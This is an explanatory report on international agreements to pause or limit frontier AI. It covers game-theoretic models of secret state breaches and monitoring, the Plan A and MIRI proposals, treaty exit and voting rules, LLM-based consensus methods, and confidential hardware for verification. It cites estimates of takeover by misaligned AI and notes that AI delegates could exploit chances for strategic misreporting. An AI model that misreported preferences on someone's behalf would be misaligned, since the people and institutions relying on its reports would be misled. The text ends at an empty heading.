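In the model, AI capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leading country goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Its computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so this growth doubles the pace once a year. More capable AI also speeds up research.

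The other country, the follower, starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, which is learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it has less left to learn from the leader. In a simplified version with constant research speed, catching up takes ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months, where G is the gap, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. When diffusion contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, a six-month lag takes about 12 months to close.

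The leader could therefore pause alone for 12 months before the follower overtook it. In Gan's scenario, this would lower the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% under a full-speed race to 29%. A joint pause can last longer, and a 24-month one would lower the probability to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale also ends the danger from the other country's systems. If the follower's development continues regardless, the probability after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

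A joint pause keeps the capability gap fixed, but the response window can still shrink. This window is the time a country has to act after its rival secretly breaks the agreement and before the breach becomes decisive. Gan measures the leader's window as the time the follower would need to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more research capacity and closes the same gap sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts a year later and 5.74 months if it starts two years later.

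Gan then models the pause as a game between two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs combine assumed values for survival, control over the future, and the costs and risks of development. Gan values survival at 1 and control at 4, which equal rivals split evenly. With a 10% risk of catastrophe and a cost of 0.2, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not its rival pauses, so both race.

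Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspections would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of discovering it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the inspectors find the programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. With a 12-month window, this requires an average of 0.032 findings a month. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

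Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. Monitoring that produces m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, it takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of discovery. Once the response window is shorter than this, any monitoring intensive enough to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it. In the example, this happens 18.9 months into the pause.

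| Change to the example | Cooperation is possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race, instead of half | Month 10.8 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
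| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, and a country that cheats loses this benefit. With cheaper monitoring, cooperation lasts for as long as the game applies. After month 31.8, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

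The dates depend on the payoffs, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. A 32% chance of discovery also leaves a cheater with a 68% chance of going undetected, which few defence ministries would accept. A government that wanted a 90% chance of discovery at the start of the pause would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. Even when cooperation is possible, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because each country will cheat if it expects the other to.

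The threat to restart, like the threat to dissolve a ten-country agreement, may not be credible. It is credible in the main example, because a country gets 1.0 by joining the race and 0.6 by waiting. But when Gan replaces the assumed catastrophe risks with the much higher ones from the scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate a breach than restart. Safety research eventually makes a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement cannot last more than a few days.

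Gan also counts the follower as successful once it passes the frozen leader. In the same scenario, a leader that ignored the breach and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first. The breach therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead. The response window shrinks in every variant that has one, which makes this result more robust than any of the dates. The window shrinks because research capacity grows during the pause, so an agreement that also limited the supply of chips could slow or stop the shrinking.

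### Plan A and the draft agreement on superintelligence

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, recommends a US-China deal called Plan A. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Under the terms summarised in Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the two countries stop all new training runs in 2029 but continue to use existing models. Large data-centre owners and chip suppliers publish their purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. Within a year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Most other countries then join. Research restarts in 2030 in full public view, pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resumes progress towards superintelligence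 in 2040.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, China might accept because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. However, this tie could also make the agreement harder to keep. In Gan's model, if the two countries are equal and a secret programme needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead, cooperation is possible only until month 12.4. If it needs six months, cooperation is never possible. Publishing all research could have a similar effect by speeding up diffusion, which should shorten the time the follower needs to catch up. Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen that time from 12 to 14.9 months.

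Plan A adds a punishment that Gan's game lacks. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize or destroy the other's machines. The threat gives each country more to lose from a breach and does not require anyone to join a dangerous race, but it has no effect on chips a government has hidden.

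Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at up to 1.5% and reports AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower looks far more dangerous because, with the help of diffusion, it reaches the frozen frontier in a year, even though its own research only matches what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. Much of the difference arises because catching up with a rival that has stopped is easier than gaining a decisive advantage over it. Negotiators would have to decide which of these outcomes they need to prevent.

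The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop development at a lower level and for longer, potentially for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms could make smaller runs dangerous, the agreement would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A council that starts with only the United States and China would govern the agreement. If sanctions failed to stop a superintelligence project, members would be allowed to disrupt it directly.

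Both proposals track newly made chips, but Plan A lets computing power grow enormously, whereas the draft agreement tightly limits training however many chips exist. In Gan's terms, a cheater under the draft agreement would need both hidden chips and better algorithms, but members would also have to give up far more than under Plan A.

### Ending an agreement

A pause or limit need not be permanent, and states may be more willing to join if they know how they can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of eight earlier treaties. None defines the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out what happens when a member wants to leave early.

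Finke considers START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest precedent. It had a 15-year term with an optional five-year extension, and a member could withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, could be extended once by up to five years, and required three months' notice of withdrawal. The two countries agreed to extend it a month before it was due to expire, but Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has lapsed.

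Finke recommends an initial term of five years for a limit on the computing power used in training. During this time, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which development could safely speed up, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke chose this notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

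| | Plan A | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Pause in new training, then a shared ceiling on capabilities | Ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on some research | Cap on computing power used in training |
| Expected members | United States and China first, then most countries | United States and China first, then as many as possible | NATO countries and China |
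| Response to a breach | Seizure or destruction of data centres | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Mainly loss of reputation |
| Duration | Gradual easing, with superintelligence around 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, potentially decades | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

A fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedents, but Finke notes that companies expecting it to end could spend the final years preparing to race. The five-year term is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, although a cap that still allows some progress differs from a full pause. The four-month notice period helps because a government that announces its withdrawal gives its rivals time to restart, which a secret breach does not. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw,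 partly because its use in earlier treaties has been contentious. North Korea, for example, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

### When inspections threaten security

The need for inspections can prevent an agreement. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, the states keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. They found this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

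AI could sharpen the conflict between verification and secrecy. An inspector learns little about how to build missiles by counting them, whereas detailed training records could help a rival reproduce a model. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their agreement. Hamamoto describes one of the less favoured scenarios in *AI 2040*, in which the talks collapse because China insists on checking American compliance for itself and the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres.

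Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources, but the model can also account for harm to security. Suppose accepting inspectors exposes each country to harm worth 0.5, a third of what it gains from cooperating. Each would then fund at most (1.5 − 0.5) / 27 = 0.037 findings a month, and deterring a breach at that rate requires a response window of about 10.3 months. Cooperation would end just before month six instead of at month 18.9. Harm above about 0.64 would rule out cooperation from the start.

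Technology that checks a secret without exposing it could make verification less risky for states. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify. Harack is less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

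### The case against such limits

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A treats a commitment problem as an information problem. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman also disputes the claim that the system requires no trust, because each side would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the bodies that settle disputes, and believe that the other would not use inspections for spying. Plan A only partly answers the first criticism, which is Fearon's argument applied to AI. Hostage data centres give a state more to lose by leaving, but a government that expected to gain enough could still leave.

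Astral Codex Ten accepts that the deal would probably not last, citing the end of New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. Plan A is therefore designed to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or so instead of halting AI indefinitely.

Better algorithms could also undermine an agreement. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader called for restrictions on sharing algorithmic research, arguing that controlling large data centres would achieve little if researchers could still discover and publish a method for training superhuman AI on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would not solve the verification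 problem either, because once both governments knew of an efficient method, each could run it without the other noticing.

Delay also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They still favour it because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the danger is remote has good reason to refuse because of these drawbacks. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have criticised Plan A on these grounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the plan, replied that the group is not against growth, but that enjoying the benefits of AI requires avoiding its dangers. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he put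 the chance of losing control of AI under current race conditions at more than 50%.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under an almost unrestrained race, though Hamamoto notes that he has little confidence in the exact figures. Five of the scenario's six authors also estimated how likely governments are to take each path, giving Plan A 3% to 15% and the race 25% to 50%.

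## Voting rules for an AI body and fair summaries of public opinion

A treaty to limit AI cannot settle every question in advance. As algorithms improve, members may have to lower the ceiling on training computation, and they will have to decide when development can speed up again. They need a rule for making these decisions together, and the rule affects which states will sign. Governments also need to know what their publics would accept. An ordinary vote reveals little of this, because voters choose among options written by someone else and can't express their views in their own words.

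### Voting rules for member states

In *Voting rules in international organizations*, the law professor Posner and his co-author Alan Sykes describe a "bewildering variety" of existing rules and explain the choice among them as a trade-off. Requiring more votes makes decisions slower to reach, but makes a majority less likely to impose something harmful on the rest. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) covers 18 bodies with this trade-off in mind. It is a rough note that draws partly on conversations with language models, so its generalisations are less reliable than the treaty rules it lists.

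| Rule | Who can block a decision | Who would join most readily | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member | States that fear being outvoted | Slow |
| Qualified majority (such as two-thirds), one vote each | Just over a third of the members | Small states | Fairly fast |
| Weighted votes | Any member or group with enough votes | Powerful states | Fast if the largest members agree |
| Double majority | Half of either of two groups | States that trust their own group | Slower than a single majority |

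A unanimity rule lets states join without the risk of being outvoted, and a state that voted for a decision is more likely to carry it out. Smaller organisations and those concerned with security tend to choose unanimity, so states would probably demand it for a body that limits AI. But it also lets a single state block a decision. Changing the basic rules of GATT, the post-war trade agreement, required unanimity. In the 1990s the major trading powers got around this by leaving and founding the World Trade Organization, and the remaining members had to accept its terms or lose their trade benefits. The United States and China could use the same tactic against a small country that blocked an AI treaty, but not against each other.

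The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 35 members, 13 of them from countries with advanced nuclear technology. It decides most matters by simple majority and its budget by two-thirds, so no single country can stop it from reporting that a state has broken its commitments. But the report goes to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. An AI agency built on this pattern could quickly report an American or Chinese breach, but the offender could then veto the response.

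At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), votes depend mainly on financial contributions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), most everyday decisions need 50% of the votes and major ones need 85%. The United States has 16.49%, so it is the only member that can block a major decision by itself. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved an increase in members' core contributions, but it could not take effect without American participation, which Congress had still not authorised by December 2025.

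Weighted voting attracts powerful states and puts off others. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, gives each country one vote and divides its council into four chambers, including one for the largest investors and one for developing countries. The United States has never joined, which Forethought tentatively attributes to the lack of weighted voting.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals uses a double majority. Under *Article 2*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members first try to reach consensus on changing the required cuts. If that fails, they can pass a change with two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries that have special terms and a majority of the other countries. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it. An earlier version of the rule, which UNEP records in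 the amendment that replaced it, required the two-thirds to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals.

An AI treaty could adapt either version. It could replace the consumption test with one based on computing power, which would give the United States the most influence. Or it could require a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of those without them. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

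Under the Montreal rule, members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, but adding a new chemical requires the longer amendment procedure. An AI body might likewise let members vote to lower the permitted size of training runs but require a new round of ratification before restricting research. Even votes on existing limits are slow under the Montreal rule, because members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting where they vote on it. In Gan's model, a country that starts cheating two years into a joint pause catches up in less than six months. A body that had to wait that long to vote could not respond in time, so it would need a faster procedure for breaches than for limits.

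### Voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose West has 50 votes, East has 49, a small country called Isle has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Shapley–Shubik index, which the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures power by considering every order in which the members could join the "yes" side one at a time. In each order, the member whose votes bring the total up to the number needed to pass is pivotal. A member's power is the proportion of orders in which it is pivotal.

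In two of the six orders, West joins first and the second member is pivotal, because 50 + 49 and 50 + 1 both reach 51. East is pivotal in one of these orders and Isle in the other. West is pivotal in the remaining four, since East and Isle have only 50 votes together. West's power is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, while East and Isle have 1/6 each, even though East has 49 votes and Isle has one.

Changing the quota can matter as much as changing the weights. If a proposal needed 52 votes, West and Isle could no longer pass it together. Isle would have no power, and West and East would have 1/2 each.

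This also happens in real organisations. In ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union has 45.6% of the votes and the other six members, including the United States and China, have 9.1% each. If ITER decided everything by simple majority, the EU would be pivotal unless it joined first or last of the seven, so it would have 5/7 (71%) of the power. ITER requires unanimity for many important matters, including its budget and new members, so each member has 1/7 of the power over these.

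The index treats every order as equally likely, which ignores alliances and rivalries. If West and East always voted against each other, Isle would decide whether West's proposals passed, and East could never pass anything. Negotiators should also check the coalitions they expect.

### Proposals for an international AI body

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organisation that built the global satellite communications network as a possible precedent for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable mental work that people do. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, so at least some European countries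 had to agree.

If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and satellite launches, fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share. The deadline stopped the Europeans from blocking such a decision forever, but the United States still needed an ally. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The other countries accepted American dominance on the condition that all members would renegotiate the terms, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

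Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design to a joint project that would build AGI while its members banned frontier training outside it. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones, such as what values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them to make the idea easier to criticise.

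On ordinary decisions, the United States would have all the power, because it could pass or block anything alone. On major ones, it would also need the support of five of the other eight founders. Counting only that requirement, the United States would be pivotal whenever it came sixth or later in a random ordering of the nine founders, which gives it 4/9 of the power and each of the others about 7%. Any four founders could block a major decision. The founders would also have power outside the voting rules. All of them would have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, and if the technology allows, decrypting the AI models would require the agreement of two-thirds of them.

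This could attract American allies, which might otherwise have no say over AGI. China would have less reason to join. Forethought would encourage China to become an ordinary member, but the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to pass any major decision without it. Countries that stay out but stop frontier training would get cheap access to the AI, a share of the equity and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Whether China would stop its own projects in return depends on how much it trusts that promise. The United States would join to share costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its supply of chips.

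In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) describes an organisation that would include companies as well as rival states. It would concentrate on preventing catastrophes and leave out constitutional and human rights values, on which the members disagree. Governments would have a veto over the basic ethical standards. Companies would take part because they control the technology and often agree on technical standards more quickly than states do. Bayer does not specify vote shares or thresholds. If a single government could use the veto, the ethical standards, which are the most divisive question, would need every government's agreement. If a veto required a majority of governments, some states would have to accept standards they had opposed.

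### What a mediator can learn from reported preferences

An AI mediator could help members look for an option with broad support, but two theorems limit any method it might use. Suppose three countries can fund only one safeguard: a chip registry, inspections or joint safety research.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Registry | Inspections | Research |
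| Country B | Inspections | Research | Registry |
| Country C | Research | Registry | Inspections |

Two of the three countries prefer the registry to inspections, two prefer inspections to research, and two prefer research to the registry. So whichever option the mediator recommends, a majority would prefer one of the other options.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better voting rules cannot remove this kind of difficulty. His theorem covers rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He required a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings and to place one option above another whenever every voter does. He also required the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how voters rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always copies one particular voter's, meets these requirements.

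The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that lying is just as hard to rule out. If at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, every rule that picks a single winner without using chance either is a dictatorship or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their ranking. Suppose the mediator holds a vote between the registry and inspections, then a vote between the winner and research. If everyone votes honestly, the registry wins the first round and research wins the second, which is Country A's last choice. But if Country A votes for inspections in the first round, inspections win both rounds, and Country A gets its second choice.

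Gibbard's proof also covers procedures that collect ratings, essays or private interviews, so a mediator cannot avoid the problem by asking for more detailed answers. The theorem does not establish how often a voter can gain by lying. A voter usually needs to know a lot about the other voters to do so, as Country A did, but an AI delegate that could predict the other delegates' reports might find such opportunities more often.

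Restricting the question can remove the incentive to lie. Suppose five countries would like a pause of 0, 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and each likes a pause less the further it is from its ideal. The mediator chooses the median, six months. If the country that wants 12 months claims to want 100, the median is still six. It could move the median only by claiming to want less than six months, which would make the pause shorter. The rule needs no payments, and no country can gain by lying. However, this guarantee holds only when the options fall on a single scale, so it fails if the countries can, for example, trade a longer pause for fewer inspections.

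### Generative social choice

Whoever writes the options on a ballot influences the result. *Generative Social Choice* (2024), by Sara Fish and colleagues, describes a way to avoid a fixed ballot by having a language model write the options from what people have said. The aim is a short list of statements that represents each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

The method queries the model in two ways. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how highly a particular person would rate a statement, given what that person has written. In a generative query, the model writes a new statement for a group of people, meant to make the r-th highest rating in the group as high as possible, where r is a number specified in the query. If r is 2, for example, the statement should be one that two people would rate very highly, whatever the others think of it.

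Suppose six people discuss AI policy and the list has room for three statements, so each statement should represent two people. For simplicity, there are only four possible statements, and each person rates all four from 0 to 10.

| Statement | Ada | Bo | Cy | Di | Ed | Flo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training until inspectors can check it | 10 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Keep training but make companies pay for harm | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 29 |
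| Speed up AI for medicine | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 22 |
| Publish all safety tests | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 31 |

If the organisers chose the three statements with the highest totals, they would leave out the one on faster medical AI. Ed and Flo are a third of the group, but neither rated any of the chosen statements above 3.

Fish and colleagues' algorithm starts with a generative query for all six people. The pause has the best second-highest rating, 9, so the algorithm adds it to the list, assigns it to Ada and Bo, and sets those two people aside. Among the remaining four, making companies pay for harm has the best second-highest rating, 8, and is assigned to Cy and Di. The last two, Ed and Flo, get the statement about medicine. Everyone has a statement they rate at 7 or more.

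The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that with n people and k statements, no group of at least n/k people all rate some statement at or above a given level while all rating their own assigned statements below it. If such a group existed, all of its members would still be present in the first round in which the algorithm set one of them aside. The model could then have written the group's preferred statement, which at least n/k people rate at or above the level, so at least n/k people must also have rated the statement it actually wrote that highly. The algorithm assigned that statement to the people who rated it highest, so the group's member must have received a statement they rated at or above the level, which contradicts the assumption.

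This proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly. Suppose instead that its predicted ratings are wrong by at most ε, and that the r-th highest rating of each statement it writes is at most δ below the best possible. The same argument then guarantees that somebody in the group gets a statement they rate no more than δ + 2ε below the level. The prediction error counts twice because the model may predict too low a rating for a statement's real supporter and too high a rating for the person who takes that supporter's place. If ε is 1 and δ is 2, the members of a group might all end up with statements they rate only 5, even though they could all have had a statement they rate 9. A 2025 paper by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia also proves guarantees for imperfect queries and for lists of limited length.

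Organisers can estimate ε by asking people to rate some statements themselves. Estimating δ is much harder, because nobody can list every statement the model might have written. If the model writes well about pauses but poorly about religious objections to AI, people with those objections may get a vague statement without anyone knowing that a better one was possible.

### Fairness while the statement is being written

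In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that asking a model for a fair statement leaves the meaning of fairness up to the model. They try to build fairness into how the model writes the statement, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They represent each participant by a copy of the model given that participant's opinion, and measure how likely each copy is to generate each token. A participant's score for a statement is the probability that their copy would generate all of it.

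The first method chooses a lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected scores, much like the Nash bargaining solution. For example, suppose four people value only the first of two statements and two people value only the second, all equally strongly. If the first statement is chosen with probability p, the product is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)², which is largest when p is 2/3. Each statement's chance of being chosen then equals its supporters' share of the group.

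A lottery of this kind is in the ex-ante core, meaning that no part of the group could use its proportional share of the probability for a lottery of its own and make one of its members better off without making another worse off. In the example, the two people could put their third of the probability on the second statement, but the lottery already does this. They would have a reason to object if the lottery always chose the first statement.

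The drawback is the number of possible statements. Even with only two choices for each token, a 50-token statement has 2⁵⁰ versions (about a million billion). Blair and Larson propose choosing several tokens at a time from a smaller set, but prove that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best lottery. The public may also find a lottery hard to accept, since a third of the group could dislike the published text.

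Their second method writes a single statement and tries to maximise the score of the person who likes it least. In the example of six people, this rule would choose making companies pay for harm, because nobody rates it below 2. The rule protects isolated people, but it resembles a unanimity requirement, since one person's strong dislike can rule out a statement that everyone else wants. Blair and Larson prove no fairness guarantee for this method.

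They tested it on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, measuring how poorly a statement fits the participant it fits worst, so lower scores are better. Their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for choosing the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements. However, unlike the Habermas Machine, their search was designed to lower this score. The Habermas Machine's statements also came from a different language model, which could have lowered the probability the scoring model assigned to them.

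The participants did not rate the new statements. In a separate check with 42 people who had written about abortion, the model's scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings, although the correlation improved when the model received more of each person's opinion. Blair and Larson recommend using the statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better.

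### Consulting a simulated public

A chatbot that answers millions of questions cannot consult the public on each one. In simulation-augmented generation, a model answers a contentious question by querying simulations of people from the relevant population and combining their replies. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, study which simulations to query. They envisage perhaps 1,000 simulated people representing a whole country, of whom the model would query only ten on any question.

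One method gives each of n people one unit of virtual money to spend on choosing k replies, each of which costs n/k units. The required rating starts high and gradually falls. As soon as the people who rate a reply at or above that level can afford it together, they buy it.

In the example of six people and three statements, each statement costs two units. Ada and Bo buy the pause when the required rating falls to 9, Cy and Di buy the payments for harm at 8, and Ed and Flo buy faster medical AI at 7. The method gives the same result as Fish and colleagues' algorithm, but the language model does not have to write a new statement in each round, so it is fast enough to use while someone is waiting for an answer.

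The guarantee is also weaker because a group large enough to deserve two of the ten replies gets at least two that some member rates highly, but it could be the same member both times. Under balanced justified representation, by contrast, every person has a statement of their own. Kraiczy and colleagues also prove that the number of simulations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the population if each person's ratings depend on how closely a reply matches their position in a shared space.

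The proofs cover only the choice of simulated people. The model could consult a representative group of ten and still write an answer that ignores half of them, a problem that Kraiczy and colleagues leave for later work. In their tests on political questions and personal advice, the budget-based approach did better than random selection and a standard clustering method, but they measured this against the pool of simulations because they had no ratings from the real people. If the simulations misrepresent rural voters, for example, even a perfect selection from the pool can misrepresent those voters. For a government preparing to negotiate over AI, simulated opinion is therefore more useful for anticipating objections than for claiming public consent.

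### When members send AI representatives

AI delegates could also take part directly in a group decision, each arguing for the person it represents. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model a two-person group in which each member uses an AI representative and decides how much to reveal to it. They compare the outcome with one in which both members take part themselves.

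The representative starts with a default guess, μ, about what people generally want. In the simplest version, if a member's true preference is θ and the member reveals a share α of the relevant information, the representative's position is αθ + (1 − α)μ. The group adopts the average of the two representatives' positions. Each member's loss is the squared distance between the group's decision and θ, plus the cost of revealing information. In the numerical examples, this cost is −ln(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nobody reveals everything.

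Suppose the group is choosing the length of a pause and the default is six months. If both members want nine months, each reveals only two-thirds of the information, because each also benefits from the other's efforts. Both representatives then argue for eight months, and the group adopts eight although both members want nine.

If one member wants nine months and the other wants three, they compete, and each reveals 8/9 of the information. The group settles on six months, as it would have if neither had revealed anything, because their efforts cancel out. Chen and colleagues emphasise that conflict makes representatives more accurate. It does in this example, but the members gain nothing from the extra accuracy.

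The default also gives an advantage to anyone whose preference is close to it. Two members who want nine months and six months would settle on 7.5 months if they took part themselves. With AI representatives, the member who wants six months says nothing, the member who wants nine reveals about 81% of the information, and the group settles on 7.2 months. A developer that chose the default could therefore influence many decisions without voting on any of them.

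Using representatives never reduces the members' combined distance from the decision, compared with taking part in person, but it is worthwhile when it saves enough effort. In the example where both members want nine months, this happens if the effort of taking part in person is more than about 2.1 for each member, in the same units as the loss.

The model assumes that people can withhold information but cannot lie. That is a serious limitation when the group averages positions. If one member wants three months and another wants nine, the second could claim to want 15 and bring the average to nine. In groups of three or more, taking the median would remove this incentive for questions with a single scale. Chen and colleagues also list privacy concerns as a reason people withhold information, so members might reveal more to a representative that could prove it kept their secrets.

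## Confidential AI intermediaries: how they work and how far they have been tested

People may hold back information even from a delegate that serves them well, because they cannot take back a secret once it is out. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow described how this hampers the sale of ideas. Buyers will not pay for an invention before they know what it is, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Selling it unseen also fails because, as *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains, buyers would offer only the average price and the sellers with the most valuable information would leave the market. The paper proposes that the buyer commit to forgetting the information if it decides not to buy, which software can do but people cannot.

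An AI agreement raises the same disclosure problem, because the training records that prove a company is complying would also help its rivals. A confidential intermediary could tell the rivals whether the company was complying without showing them the records.

### Trusted execution environments

Most designs for a confidential AI intermediary use a trusted execution environment, hardware that runs a program in isolation and can prove to outsiders which program is running. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read or change it.

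The proof is called remote attestation. An outsider sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key held in the hardware. The outsider checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has already inspected. The random number prevents the computer's owner from reusing an old proof.

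Cryptographic methods can also compute on secret data, without requiring trust in a chip maker, but they are far too slow for most uses of language models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one that takes about five minutes to produce each token with a small model. Trusted execution environments typically slow a model down by less than 7%.

### The NDAI model

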